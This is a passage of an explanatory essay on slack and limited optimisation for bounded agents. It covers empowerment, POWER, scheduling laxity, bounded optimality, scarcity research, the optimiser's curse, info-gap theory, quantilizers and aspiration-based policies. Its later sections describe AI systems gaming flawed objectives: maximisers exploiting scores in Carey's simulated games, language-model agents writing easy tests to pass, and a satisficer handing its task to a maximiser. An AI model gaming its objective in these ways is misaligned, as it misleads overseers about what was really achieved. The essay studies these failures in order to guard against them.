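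Both measures also depend on the time horizon. Suppose every storeroom has a trapdoor into the same cellar, and the robot falls through it one step after entering. The hall's empowerment is still 3 bits over one step, but it is zero over two. If all the rewards are independent, the hall's POWER falls from 0.85 when γ is 0.1 to 0.54 when γ is 0.9.

### Options the agent can't use

Suppose someone rewires a lift so that each of its ten buttons leads reliably to the wrong floor. A visitor's empowerment is still 3.3 bits, because different buttons still lead to different floors. His POWER is also unchanged, because V* is the value of acting optimally, which here means pressing whichever button leads to the floor he wants. But a visitor who trusts the labels will go to the wrong floor on his first try.

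Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study the gap between influencing the world and achieving a goal in it. One of their measures, which Heitzig developed with Potham, starts from a list of possible goals. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the agent would attain it if it tried, given how the agent really behaves. The agent's power is then

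log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is at least 1. If every goal is either certain or impossible, this is the logarithm of the number of goals the agent can attain. A ζ above 1 favours reliability. When ζ is 2, two goals with a 50% chance each add up to 0.5, while one certain goal counts as 1. The visitor in the rewired lift has no chance of reaching any floor he aims for, so the sum is zero and his power is minus infinity.

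Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that power over goals implies empowerment but not the reverse. If an agent can attain any one of N mutually exclusive goals with certainty, its empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits. But an agent can also have unlimited empowerment over things that are useless for every goal it might have, such as an endless row of interchangeable storerooms. The two measures can disagree in less contrived cases too. In their simulations of random one-step environments, which excluded both useless influence and scrambled controls, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

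For bounded agents, a measure based on real behaviour is probably better, since it doesn't count a helpful neighbour the baker has never heard of. But it requires more information, because someone has to list the goals and predict how the agent would pursue each one, including goals it has never had. Turner and colleagues also offer a version of POWER that doesn't assume optimal behaviour, but it too needs a model of what the agent would do instead.

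### The cost of computing them

Even with all the necessary information, these measures can take a lot of computing. Counting reachable states is easy in a small deterministic world, but in a noisy one a program has to search for the distribution of actions that gives the highest mutual information. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action, and when states are continuous it has to estimate the effect of each adjustment by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot to run while operating, and proposes an approximation.

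Empowerment becomes much harder to compute as the agent looks further ahead. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) simulates an agent that moves between rooms with up to nine actions at each step. It computes empowerment only five steps ahead, partly to keep the calculation manageable. Nine actions per step give 59,049 sequences of five steps and about 3.5 billion sequences of ten.

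Computing POWER exactly requires finding the best plan for every reward function in the average, so an agent would have to solve its planning problem many times, mostly for goals it doesn't have. An agent with a deadline may do better to check only whether it can still do a few things it is likely to need to do, such as get home.

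## Slack for an agent whose thinking takes time

An agent that works out its slack before acting uses time or energy to do so, often the same resources whose slack it wants to know. Arbital's short reference entry *Bounded agent* includes in its definition that time keeps passing in the outside world while the agent deliberates. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee from a predator. The predator would probably eat the antelope before it finished considering every possible path.

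The delivery robot can lose out in the same way. Suppose it normally plans seven deliveries, for an expected score of 7.00. With 100 units of battery charge, the best plan is eight, which scores 7.24, but working this out uses one unit. With the 99 units left, eight deliveries would score only 4.26, because the robot would not have enough charge if a second delivery used more than usual, and seven would score 6.95. Both scores are lower than the 7.00 it would have expected if it had kept to its usual plan without thinking.

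### Laxity and slack stealing

Engineers who program computers to control cars or factory machines have to fit many jobs around deadlines. They define a job's *laxity* as

laxity = deadline − current time − remaining work.

Suppose the robot's processor has two jobs at time zero. An obstacle check needs 20 milliseconds and is due at 50, and a route update needs 30 and is due at 100. Their laxities are 30 and 70. A job's laxity stays the same while it runs, because the remaining work shrinks as fast as the deadline approaches. While the job waits, its laxity falls by a millisecond every millisecond. Once its laxity reaches zero, the processor must run the job without a break, because a job with negative laxity will miss its deadline.

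Laxity is a good measure of slack for a single job because it comes in degrees, can be negative, and takes only two subtractions to compute. With several jobs, it can overstate the slack. If two jobs each need 6 milliseconds and both are due at 10, each has a laxity of 4, but together they need 12, so one will be late. To find the processor's slack, we take each deadline and subtract the current time and all the work due by then. The smallest result is the time the processor can safely spend on something else, as long as no other urgent jobs arrive. For the robot, the results are 50 − 20 = 30 and 100 − 50 = 50, so it has 30 milliseconds.

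*Slack stealing*, which John Lehoczky and Sandra Ramos-Thuel introduced in 1992, runs optional work in that time. Suppose a customer's message arrives at time zero and takes 25 milliseconds to answer. If optional work has to wait until the processor is idle, the answer is ready at 75 milliseconds. A slack-stealing scheduler answers the message first, by 25, then finishes the obstacle check at 45 and the route update at 75, both still by their deadlines.

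This is safe only if the processor's remaining work isn't underestimated. If the obstacle check can take 30 milliseconds on a busy street, the processor has only 20 milliseconds to spare, and answering the message first could make the check late. Engineers therefore plan for the longest time each job could take. Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel computed a table of available slack in advance, because calculating it while the system runs would use up some of that slack.

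### What a computation is worth

Laxity measures how long an agent can think, but not whether thinking would help. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus what the agent loses by the delay.

Suppose the robot can go along the canal, which uses 10 units of charge, or through the market, which uses either 6 or 12 with equal probability. The market averages 9, so the robot should go that way if it leaves now. But with a two-minute calculation on data it already has, the robot could find out how much charge the market route would use. It could then take that route if it uses 6 units and the canal otherwise, for an average of 8. The calculation saves one unit on average, ignoring the little charge needed to run it. If the canal route used 13 units, the calculation would be worthless because the robot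 would go through the market either way.

Whether the robot should run the calculation depends on its slack in time. If the customer doesn't need the parcel yet, a two-minute delay does no harm and the robot should run it. If the parcel is already late, and each minute of delay is as bad as losing a unit of charge, the robot should leave at once. Spare time is therefore valuable partly because an agent can use it to think, and slack in one resource can help save another.

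An agent that judges computations one at a time can stop thinking too soon, because two calculations together may change its choice even when neither could alone.

### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program can be perfectly rational in principle and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. They propose a different standard, *bounded optimality*. Let V(l, M, E) be how well an agent does when program l runs on machine M in environment E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest V of all the programs M can run.

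"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" uses a mail-sorting machine as its main example. Suppose each letter reaches the sorting gate one second after a camera sees it, and the program reads the address in 0.6 seconds, then sits idle for 0.4. If a better program could use 0.9 seconds and misread fewer addresses, the machine has at most 0.1 seconds to spare. Under bounded optimality, slack would therefore be how much slower the machine could be before the best score any program could achieve on it fell, not how long the present program sits idle.

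Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people, under the name *resource rationality*. They look for the mental strategy with the best expected result after subtracting the value of the time and effort it uses. Suppose someone chooses between two options by recalling past cases, and each case points to the better option with probability 0.7. She is right 70% of the time if she recalls one case, 78% if she follows the majority of three, and 84% with five. If a correct choice is worth 1 and the time and effort of recalling each case are worth 0.03, three cases are best. If they are worth 0.05, she should stop at one case, even though she will be wrong 30% of the time.

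With more slack, an agent would give up less by taking the time to recall another case, and might avoid some mistakes by doing so. Someone who sees only the agent's mistakes therefore can't tell whether she lacks ability or time.

### A charge for leaving the default

Ortega and Braun put the cost of thinking into a single formula. The agent has a default policy, p₀, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't think at all. It chooses a new policy, p, to maximise

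Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first term is expected utility. The second is a penalty for thinking, which is zero if the agent keeps to its default and rises as it moves away. A higher β reduces the penalty for a given departure from the default.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down possibilities. The amount needed depends only on the probability of what remains, increases as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. Narrowing to a quarter of the possibilities must therefore take twice as much as narrowing to half, and only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions.

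The best policy makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). Suppose the robot's default is to plan seven, eight or nine deliveries with equal probability:

| β | Chance of planning 7, 8 and 9 | Expected score | Score minus the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| 0.1 | 42%, 43%, 15% | 5.56 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 44%, 56%, 0% | 7.13 | 6.72 |
| 10 | 8%, 92%, 0% | 7.22 | 7.14 |
| Unlimited | 0%, 100%, 0% | 7.24 | 7.24 |

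Most of the benefit comes from ruling out nine, which takes little thought. Reliably telling eight from seven takes much more thought and gains only about a tenth of a delivery.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that the charge can also stand for a fixed capacity, as if the agent sent its decision through a channel that carries limited information, and 1/β is then the shadow price of that capacity. Picking one of three equally likely plans for certain takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A robot that can process 3 bits has 1.42 bits to spare, so the shadow price is zero. Thinking therefore has its own slack variable, like the one for battery charge.

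The last column of the table is a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed score that the robot would accept instead of choosing for itself. Extra options can lower it, whereas in Kreps's theorem a larger menu is never worse. If the robot's default covers only seven and eight, the certainty equivalent is 7.13 when β is 1. Adding nine cuts this to 6.72, because the robot has to think to reject nine. A default that gave no weight to nine would avoid the loss, so good habits can replace some spare capacity for thinking.

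An important weakness of the formula is that it counts how far a choice moves but not how hard the choice is to make. If an agent starts out evenly split on whether a huge logic puzzle has a solution, the formula counts at most one bit for finding out, even if the search takes a computer a year.

### The regress

Deciding how much slack to keep uses up slack, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best deliberation also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

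One solution is to optimise the agent's program instead of each thought. A designer works out a rule in advance, and the agent only has to follow it. For example, the robot needs only a single comparison to apply its rule of turning back below 25 units. If the designer spends an hour of computing on a rule that the robot uses 10,000 times, that averages about a third of a second of computing per use.

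This moves the regress to the designer, who is also bounded, though she usually has more time than the robot. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard that may be easier to meet, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, on hard enough problems, the program must do as well on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. The extra speed is a kind of slack that makes up for flaws in the design.

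Herbert Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means setting a level that counts as good enough and stopping at the first option that reaches it. This takes little computation, but someone still has to set the level.

An agent can also stop the regress by setting an upper limit on what is at stake. Choosing eight deliveries over seven gains the robot 0.24, so thinking about that choice, or about whether to think about it, can't gain it more than that. If the next step of thinking would lose it more than 0.24, the robot should act. But this works only once the robot knows the stakes, and a robot that hadn't yet ruled out nine deliveries would badly underestimate them.

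### Noticing what nobody was looking for

All these methods assume that the agent knows which question it is thinking about. Raemon's *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* describes a benefit of slack that doesn't fit this assumption. Raemon's team had taken on many difficult projects at once, and he was listing the dangers to John Wentworth: exhausted resources, simultaneous crises, unpleasantness and less room to act on principle. Wentworth replied that he was most interested in having the space to notice subtle things and think about them.

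Raemon explains why time to mull over half-formed ideas is the first thing an overloaded person loses. They have to deal with urgent work, and if they skip rest for long enough, exhaustion eventually forces them to take it. But nothing forces them to mull over an idea, so they miss something they might have noticed and never find out. He thinks this matters most for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

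In principle, the value of information covers this. An agent with probabilities for everything it might discover could calculate the average benefit of an idle afternoon, as the robot did for its route calculation. But a bounded agent can't list discoveries it has never thought of. If it counts only the discoveries it can list, it will set the afternoon's value too low, perhaps at zero.

The agent could instead estimate the value of free time from its record. Suppose someone has taken ten free afternoons of four hours each, and one of them produced an idea that saved 60 hours. That is an average of six hours saved per four-hour afternoon. But the estimate depends on a single lucky afternoon, and someone who has never had a free afternoon has no record at all. The value of information seems to be the right concept, but an agent usually can't compute it before deciding how much slack to keep.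 It probably has to set aside some time by rule and adjust the amount later. More slack isn't always better, because someone with only free afternoons would have little experience to reflect on.

### Whether a shortage of money impairs thinking

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that a lack of money also reduces people's capacity to think. If they are right, losing one kind of slack makes it harder to recover. In 2013 they and two colleagues, Anandi Mani and Jiaying Zhao, published the best-known evidence. They asked people at a New Jersey shopping mall to imagine a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, then tested their reasoning. Poorer shoppers did about as well as richer ones after imagining the $150 repair, but worse after imagining the $1,500 one.

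They also tested sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterwards. In one test, farmers saw a number such as 888 and had to say how many digits it had, not which digit it showed. *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) estimates from the original data on 451 farmers that response times were 19% longer before the harvest.

Carvalho and his co-authors then looked for the same effect around payday. They randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or after being paid. In the larger of their two studies, the median participant surveyed before payday had a third less in the bank and had spent a third less in the past week. Yet the before-payday group was 0.3% faster on the digit test and no less accurate. The study was large enough to detect an effect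 a tenth the size of the farmers'. The smaller study found no significant difference in memory or in resisting tempting wrong answers.

The before-payday group did choose differently about money, putting about $10.60 more of a $500 budget into the earlier payment when they could receive it the same day. They were no more impatient than the other group when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later. Carvalho and colleagues therefore suspect that a shortage of cash, not weaker self-control, was the cause. Someone who can't borrow has good reason to value a dollar more before payday.

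Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues reanalysed the larger study in a reply, *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*. People who took the test in the last three days before payday scored 4.8% lower than the group tested after payday. But they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the choice of measure, and that participants chose when to take the survey, so those who left it late may have differed in other ways.

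They also point out that the American participants knew when their money would arrive, while the farmers were unsure of the date and the amount. They cite a 2019 study of Brazilian farmers by Lichand and Mani, in which low income impaired thinking only in the poorest areas, while uncertainty about income impaired it across a wide range of incomes. If that is right, predictable income may protect thinking more than higher income does, much as predictable arrivals shorten a queue.

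Other claims about the psychology of scarcity have replicated unevenly. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, repeated 20 studies, many of which tested the effects of making people think about scarcity, and got considerably varied results. One claim is that scarcity makes people less easily swayed by how a choice is framed. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the audit's attempt to replicate this as a failure and a 2023 attempt as a success. FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity* reports that reminders of scarcity had no overall effect on generosity in another of the audit's replications. We can infer little from these results about the farmers, who were really short of money.

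A more direct challenge concerns "tunnelling", the claim that scarcity focuses attention on the scarce resource at the expense of everything else. The main evidence was a 2012 experiment in which people fired blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had 15. Poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot, 2.31 against 1.67. When players could borrow shots at 100% interest, the poor ones borrowed a larger share of their budget and did worse.

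tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, found a simpler explanation. Early shots on each level score more because more targets are left, and the poor had only early shots. Over the first three shots, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The poor also ran out of shots, and so had the chance to borrow, on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for the rich. When they had that chance, they borrowed 69% of the time, while the rich always did.

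tho Pesch and colleagues then ran a new version in which both groups had equally many chances to buy insurance against losing points. The poor bought about as many of the eight good policies as the rich, 4.7 against 4.9, and fewer of the two bad ones. The paper also cites correlational evidence that people are more likely to notice an unexpected event, such as a gorilla appearing in a video, just before payday. This counts slightly against the noticing argument, though spotting a gorilla is very different from mulling over a problem for weeks.

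The best-supported effect of a shortage is therefore that people choose differently because they have different options. The farmers' slower responses may still reflect a loss of thinking capacity, perhaps caused by uncertainty, but the payday experiments didn't reproduce that loss. For now, a measure of slack should count money and thinking time separately, without assuming that losing one reduces the other.

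## Accepting a lower score to avoid a fragile choice

An agent that holds back charge, money or time relies on a model to decide how much, and the model may be wrong. To protect itself, the agent can also leave slack in the objective by picking a plan that scores slightly below the best on its model but will still do well if the model is off.

A *fragile choice* is one that scores best according to the agent's model but much worse if the model is slightly wrong. For example, the robot's nine-delivery plan scores 9 if every delivery uses exactly 10 units of charge, but −3.25 if one delivery in ten uses 15. In the landscape picture of slack, the plan is on a sharp peak instead of a plateau. Doyle's controller was fragile in the same way, because a tiny error in its model could make it unstable.

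### The optimiser's curse

Even if an agent's estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option it picks will usually be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the robot has two routes that use the same amount of charge. It estimates how much charge each route would save, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The robot picks the route that looks better, which is the one with the more favourable error. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The errors average zero and the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the robot overestimates the saving from its chosen route by about 0.56 units on average.

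With three routes, the distance from the highest error to the lowest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps and averages 1.69. By symmetry, the highest error averages half that distance above zero, or 0.85. For ten routes, we need the whole distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all ten are below x is F(x)¹⁰, which gives an average highest error of 1.54. This average is about 2.0 for 30 routes and about 3.2 for a thousand.

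These routes are equally good, so the robot loses nothing by picking any of them. The harm comes from trusting the estimate and cutting its reserve to match. An agent that searches harder therefore needs a larger reserve.

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Let e be an option's estimated value and v its true value, and let c be the option the agent chooses and b the one that is really best. Then

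e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The left inequality holds because b's true value is at least as high as c's, and the right one holds because c's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last quantity averages zero, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

The curse weakens as the options move apart. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it overrates its choice by 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the robot has its own weight wrong and this shifts every route's estimate by the same amount, the error can't favour one route over another.

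### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is the mildest case of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes four forms of the law. Suppose a company judges how well its robots choose routes by the charge they have left when they return:

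- *Regressional*: the robot with the most charge left was probably lucky as well as good. This is the optimiser's curse.
- *Causal*: a bigger battery raises the charge left without improving the routes.
- *Extremal*: a robot that never leaves the depot has the most charge of all.
- *Adversarial*: mechanics whose bonus depends on the figure top up the batteries before anyone reads it.

According to *Embedded Agency*, these forms tend to appear in that order as optimisation becomes more powerful. A small trial can therefore be misleading. If the company compares ten ordinary robots, luck will affect the results a little, and the company may conclude that the measure works. A reserve can cover errors of that kind because their typical size is predictable, but it helps much less against the extremal form, where the measure is no longer related to the goal at all.

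### Why a threshold is not enough

Satisficing, Simon's rule of stopping at the first option that is good enough, does not reliably prevent fragile choices, because a threshold rules out only low-scoring options and fragile choices have high scores. Suppose the robot's owner asks for an expected score of at least 6. Plans of six, seven and eight deliveries all qualify. If that is the only requirement, a robot that always takes the highest-scoring plan meets it.

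Simon's version does add something, because an agent that stops early compares fewer options, but this helps only if the threshold is modest. Suppose every option on a long list is really worth 0, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that accepts the first estimate above 1 looks at about six options on average and overrates its choice by 1.53, almost exactly as much as if it had picked the highest of ten estimates. With a threshold of 0, it looks at two options on average and overrates its choice by 0.80.

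*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the further problem that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser. If the robot can hand its planning to a program that searches for the highest possible score, that is an effective way to reach 6. The owner therefore needs both a test of which plans are acceptable and a rule for choosing among them.

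### Info-gap robustness

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* tells the agent to take the acceptable plan that can survive the largest error. The agent starts from an estimate and surrounds it with a set U(h), which contains every possibility within a distance h. For a plan and a required level of performance,

robustness = the largest h such that the plan meets the requirement everywhere in U(h).

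This is the same margin, except that the agent sets the requirement itself. *Robust satisficing* means setting that requirement and then choosing the most robust plan.

Suppose the robot uses an estimated 10 units per delivery, and let U(h) contain every consumption per delivery up to 10(1 + h). The trip home still uses 10 units. A plan of n deliveries gets the robot home if 10n(1 + h) + 10 ≤ 100, so its robustness is 9/n − 1.

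| Deliveries planned | Overrun the plan tolerates | Expected score if one delivery in ten uses 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | −3.25 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 7.24 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 7.00 |
| 6 | 50% | 6.00 |

If the owner insists on nine deliveries, the robot can't tolerate any overrun. If she will accept seven, it plans seven and can tolerate an overrun of 28.6%. This plan scores 0.24 less than the best fixed plan, but she doesn't need to know how likely a delivery is to overrun or assign a value to the robot. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that, in general, a requirement equal to the estimated outcome has zero robustness, and an agent gains robustness by requiring less.

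The requirement can also change which option is best. When each option has an estimated value e and an error scale s, its robustness is (e − requirement)/s. Suppose one district is expected to bring in £10 an outing with an error scale of 4, and another £8 with an error scale of 1. If the owner needs £5, the robustness is 1.25 for the first district and 3 for the second. If she needs £7.50, it is 0.63 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so she should switch from the second to the first.

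If every option has the same error scale, however, the most robust option is the one with the highest estimate, so the agent makes the same choice as a maximiser and overrates it just as much. The agent is protected only because it requires less than the estimate. With ten equally good options, the requirement must be more than 1.54 standard deviations below the estimate before the average outcome meets it.

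Ben-Haim (2012) argues that more robust decisions are sometimes also more likely to succeed. In the two-district example, if the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 4 and 1, the more robust option is always more likely to meet the requirement. But this depends on the two error distributions having the same shape, which an agent with no probabilities can't check.

### Whether info-gap is worst-case analysis in disguise

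The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of the theory, proves in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011) that info-gap robustness is a case of Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, which ranks choices by their worst outcomes. The proof assigns each pair of a distance h and a possibility u the value h if the plan meets the requirement at u, and minus infinity if it doesn't. For a given h, the worst value over U(h) is h if the plan always succeeds there and minus infinity otherwise. The robustness is therefore the largest of these worst values.

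His more damaging objection is that the analysis is local. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* equates info-gap robustness with the *radius of stability*, the size of the smallest disturbance around a given point that causes failure. Suppose an engineer guesses that a motor will run at 20 turns a second and must choose between two mountings. The first fails below 15 and above 25, while the second fails only between 22 and 23, where it resonates. The first has a robustness of 5 and the second only 2, although the second works at nearly every speed. The first is the better choice if 20 is a good estimate, but the second is probably better if 20 is a wild guess. Sniedovich concludes that info-gap is thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty, which is what its supporters recommend it for.

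Ben-Haim's reply, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), is that his method selects a policy without anyone having to specify how wrong the model is. In the robot example, a maximin planner must first specify the largest overrun. The safe plan is six deliveries if she specifies 50% and seven if she specifies 25%. An info-gap planner who requires seven deliveries gets seven in either case. The two methods therefore need different inputs from the user, even though one formula can express both. Sometimes a requirement is easier to state than a worst case, as when the owner has promised seven customers. But Ben-Haim's reply doesn't address locality. His method seems well suited to an agent with a decent estimate and no idea of the error's distribution, but poorly suited to one whose estimate is itself a guess.

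### Quantilizers

Info-gap robustness protects against errors near the estimate. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which she introduced in a 2016 paper, guards against errors anywhere, provided that the agent has a trustworthy source of ordinary behaviour to draw on. It needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under that behaviour, such as the choices of a human dispatcher. It then works as follows:

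1. Rank the actions by their score on the agent's model.
2. Starting from the top, collect actions until their total base probability reaches a chosen fraction q.
3. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When q is 1, the agent copies the dispatcher. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions she might take.

The safety guarantee follows from how the third step rescales the probabilities. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. For an action in the top group, Q(a) = D(a)/q, and for an action outside it, Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the boundary gets something in between. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is a cost that the model leaves out, and is never negative, then

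Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied the dispatcher, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly.

Suppose the dispatcher has a thousand plans that she uses equally often. In the robot's model, their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest-scoring plan crosses a frozen canal that the map shows as pavement. Any robot that follows it falls through the ice, and its owner loses the equivalent of 20 deliveries.

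| Rule | Score on the model | Chance of taking the canal | Score after the hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the dispatcher | 6.0 | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 6.7 | 1% | 6.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 7.1 | 10% | 5.1 |
| Maximise | 7.3 | 100% | −12.7 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up 0.6 on the model but does best of the four in reality. With q = 0.01 it does worse than the dispatcher, and choosing a good q requires some idea of the hidden cost. Taylor also proved that if an agent knows only a limit on the base distribution's expected cost, no other rule gives a higher score than a quantilizer for the same worst-case expected cost.

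A quantilizer's safety and performance both depend on its base distribution. If the dispatcher's own plans lost a robot on 5% of outings, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could lose one on half of them. If she would never think of an excellent shortcut, the quantilizer will never take it. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of six steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times more likely than under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses repeated decisions by assuming that costs at different steps are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

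The guarantee also fails if the model leaves out benefits as well as costs. Hidden benefits in some of the dispatcher's plans could offset hidden harms in others, so she does no net harm, but the quantilizer's top group could contain only the harmful plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilization when the model can underestimate an action without limit but overestimate it only by a fixed amount.

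Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, the program had to drive a car out of a valley, but its score measured how far right the car was, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning, and fell over. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey's networks learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games and only approximated a true quantilizer, which may be why the theory predicted so little.

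### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still ranks actions from worst to best. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces this ranking with an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some quantity. Values above the range are no better than values below it.

When the aspiration concerns a single quantity, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state. At each step it picks a candidate action by any method. If that action would leave the expected total below the aspiration, the agent randomizes between it and another that would leave the total above, with probabilities that bring the average back into range. After seeing what happens, it sets a new aspiration that it can still meet in the remaining steps. If the original aspiration was feasible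 and the model is right, the agent is certain to fulfil it.

Slack here is the width of the range. Dima and colleagues describe a trade-off between saving slack by keeping the range wide, which leaves more acceptable behaviour for later steps, and using it now by narrowing the range, which gives the agent more freedom in its next action. They suggest using this freedom for safety, for example by favouring actions close to a default policy or avoiding states from which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. They advise against optimising such criteria outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation.

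An agent can meet an aspiration about averages in bad ways. If the owner asks for an average of seven deliveries, the robot could toss a coin between six and eight. It would then be lost on 1.9% of outings, compared with about 0.02% if it always plans seven. To prevent this, the method allows the owner to set a range for the chance of loss as well. With a limit of 0.1%, the robot could plan eight deliveries on at most 2.6% of outings.

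The guarantee holds only within the agent's model. If the map shows ice as pavement, the calculated averages will be wrong too. The agent has less reason than a maximiser to seek out the places where the map's errors most inflate the score, but unlike a quantilizer, it has no limit on how often it goes there.

### Limited optimisation in learned systems

Developers of language models already use methods that resemble quantilization. In *best-of-N sampling*, a program draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the best of ten has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the top tenth averages 1.75. The quantilizer therefore scores higher on average under the same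 limit, as Taylor's theorem implies.

Another common method penalises a model during training for departing from its earlier behaviour. As a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that Ortega and Braun use to penalise thinking. It limits departures on average, which is weaker than limiting each action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of log 10 and can raise an action's probability from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to about one in five.

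*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that a uniform limit on optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it would restrict useful planning along with harmful planning. This is a judgement, and the paper does not measure the loss. It presents a shorter planning horizon as more promising, citing Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents on the immediate results of each step plus an overseer's approval of that step. In one task, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Training on the final result can reward the agent for writing easy tests, but the step-by-step method avoided this kind of multi-step cheating. However, the agent gives up plans whose benefit the overseer can't foresee, which would include some good ones.

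Another line of work uses data to decide how much protection the agent needs. *Conformal prediction* turns a learned predictor's output into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, as long as future cases resemble past ones. The agent can then plan for the worst outcome in the set. For the robot with eight deliveries planned, the set "at most two costly deliveries" covers 96% of outings. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) places such methods between the extremes of avoiding all action, which is safe but useless, and maximising expected utility, which can carry a significant probability of poor outcomes.

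### Whether a correct prior would be enough

Some decision theorists would say that these procedures are unnecessary. Smith and Winkler show that the curse disappears if an agent uses Bayes' rule to combine its estimates with a correct *prior* (a probability distribution over the true values before the agent sees any estimates) and then chooses the option with the highest resulting estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the same case on LessWrong.

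Suppose the true values of ten options vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the agent's estimates. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of the ten averages 2.18. Half the variance in the estimates comes from error, so the agent should halve each estimate. The highest then averages 1.09, which is also the average true value of the option it chooses.

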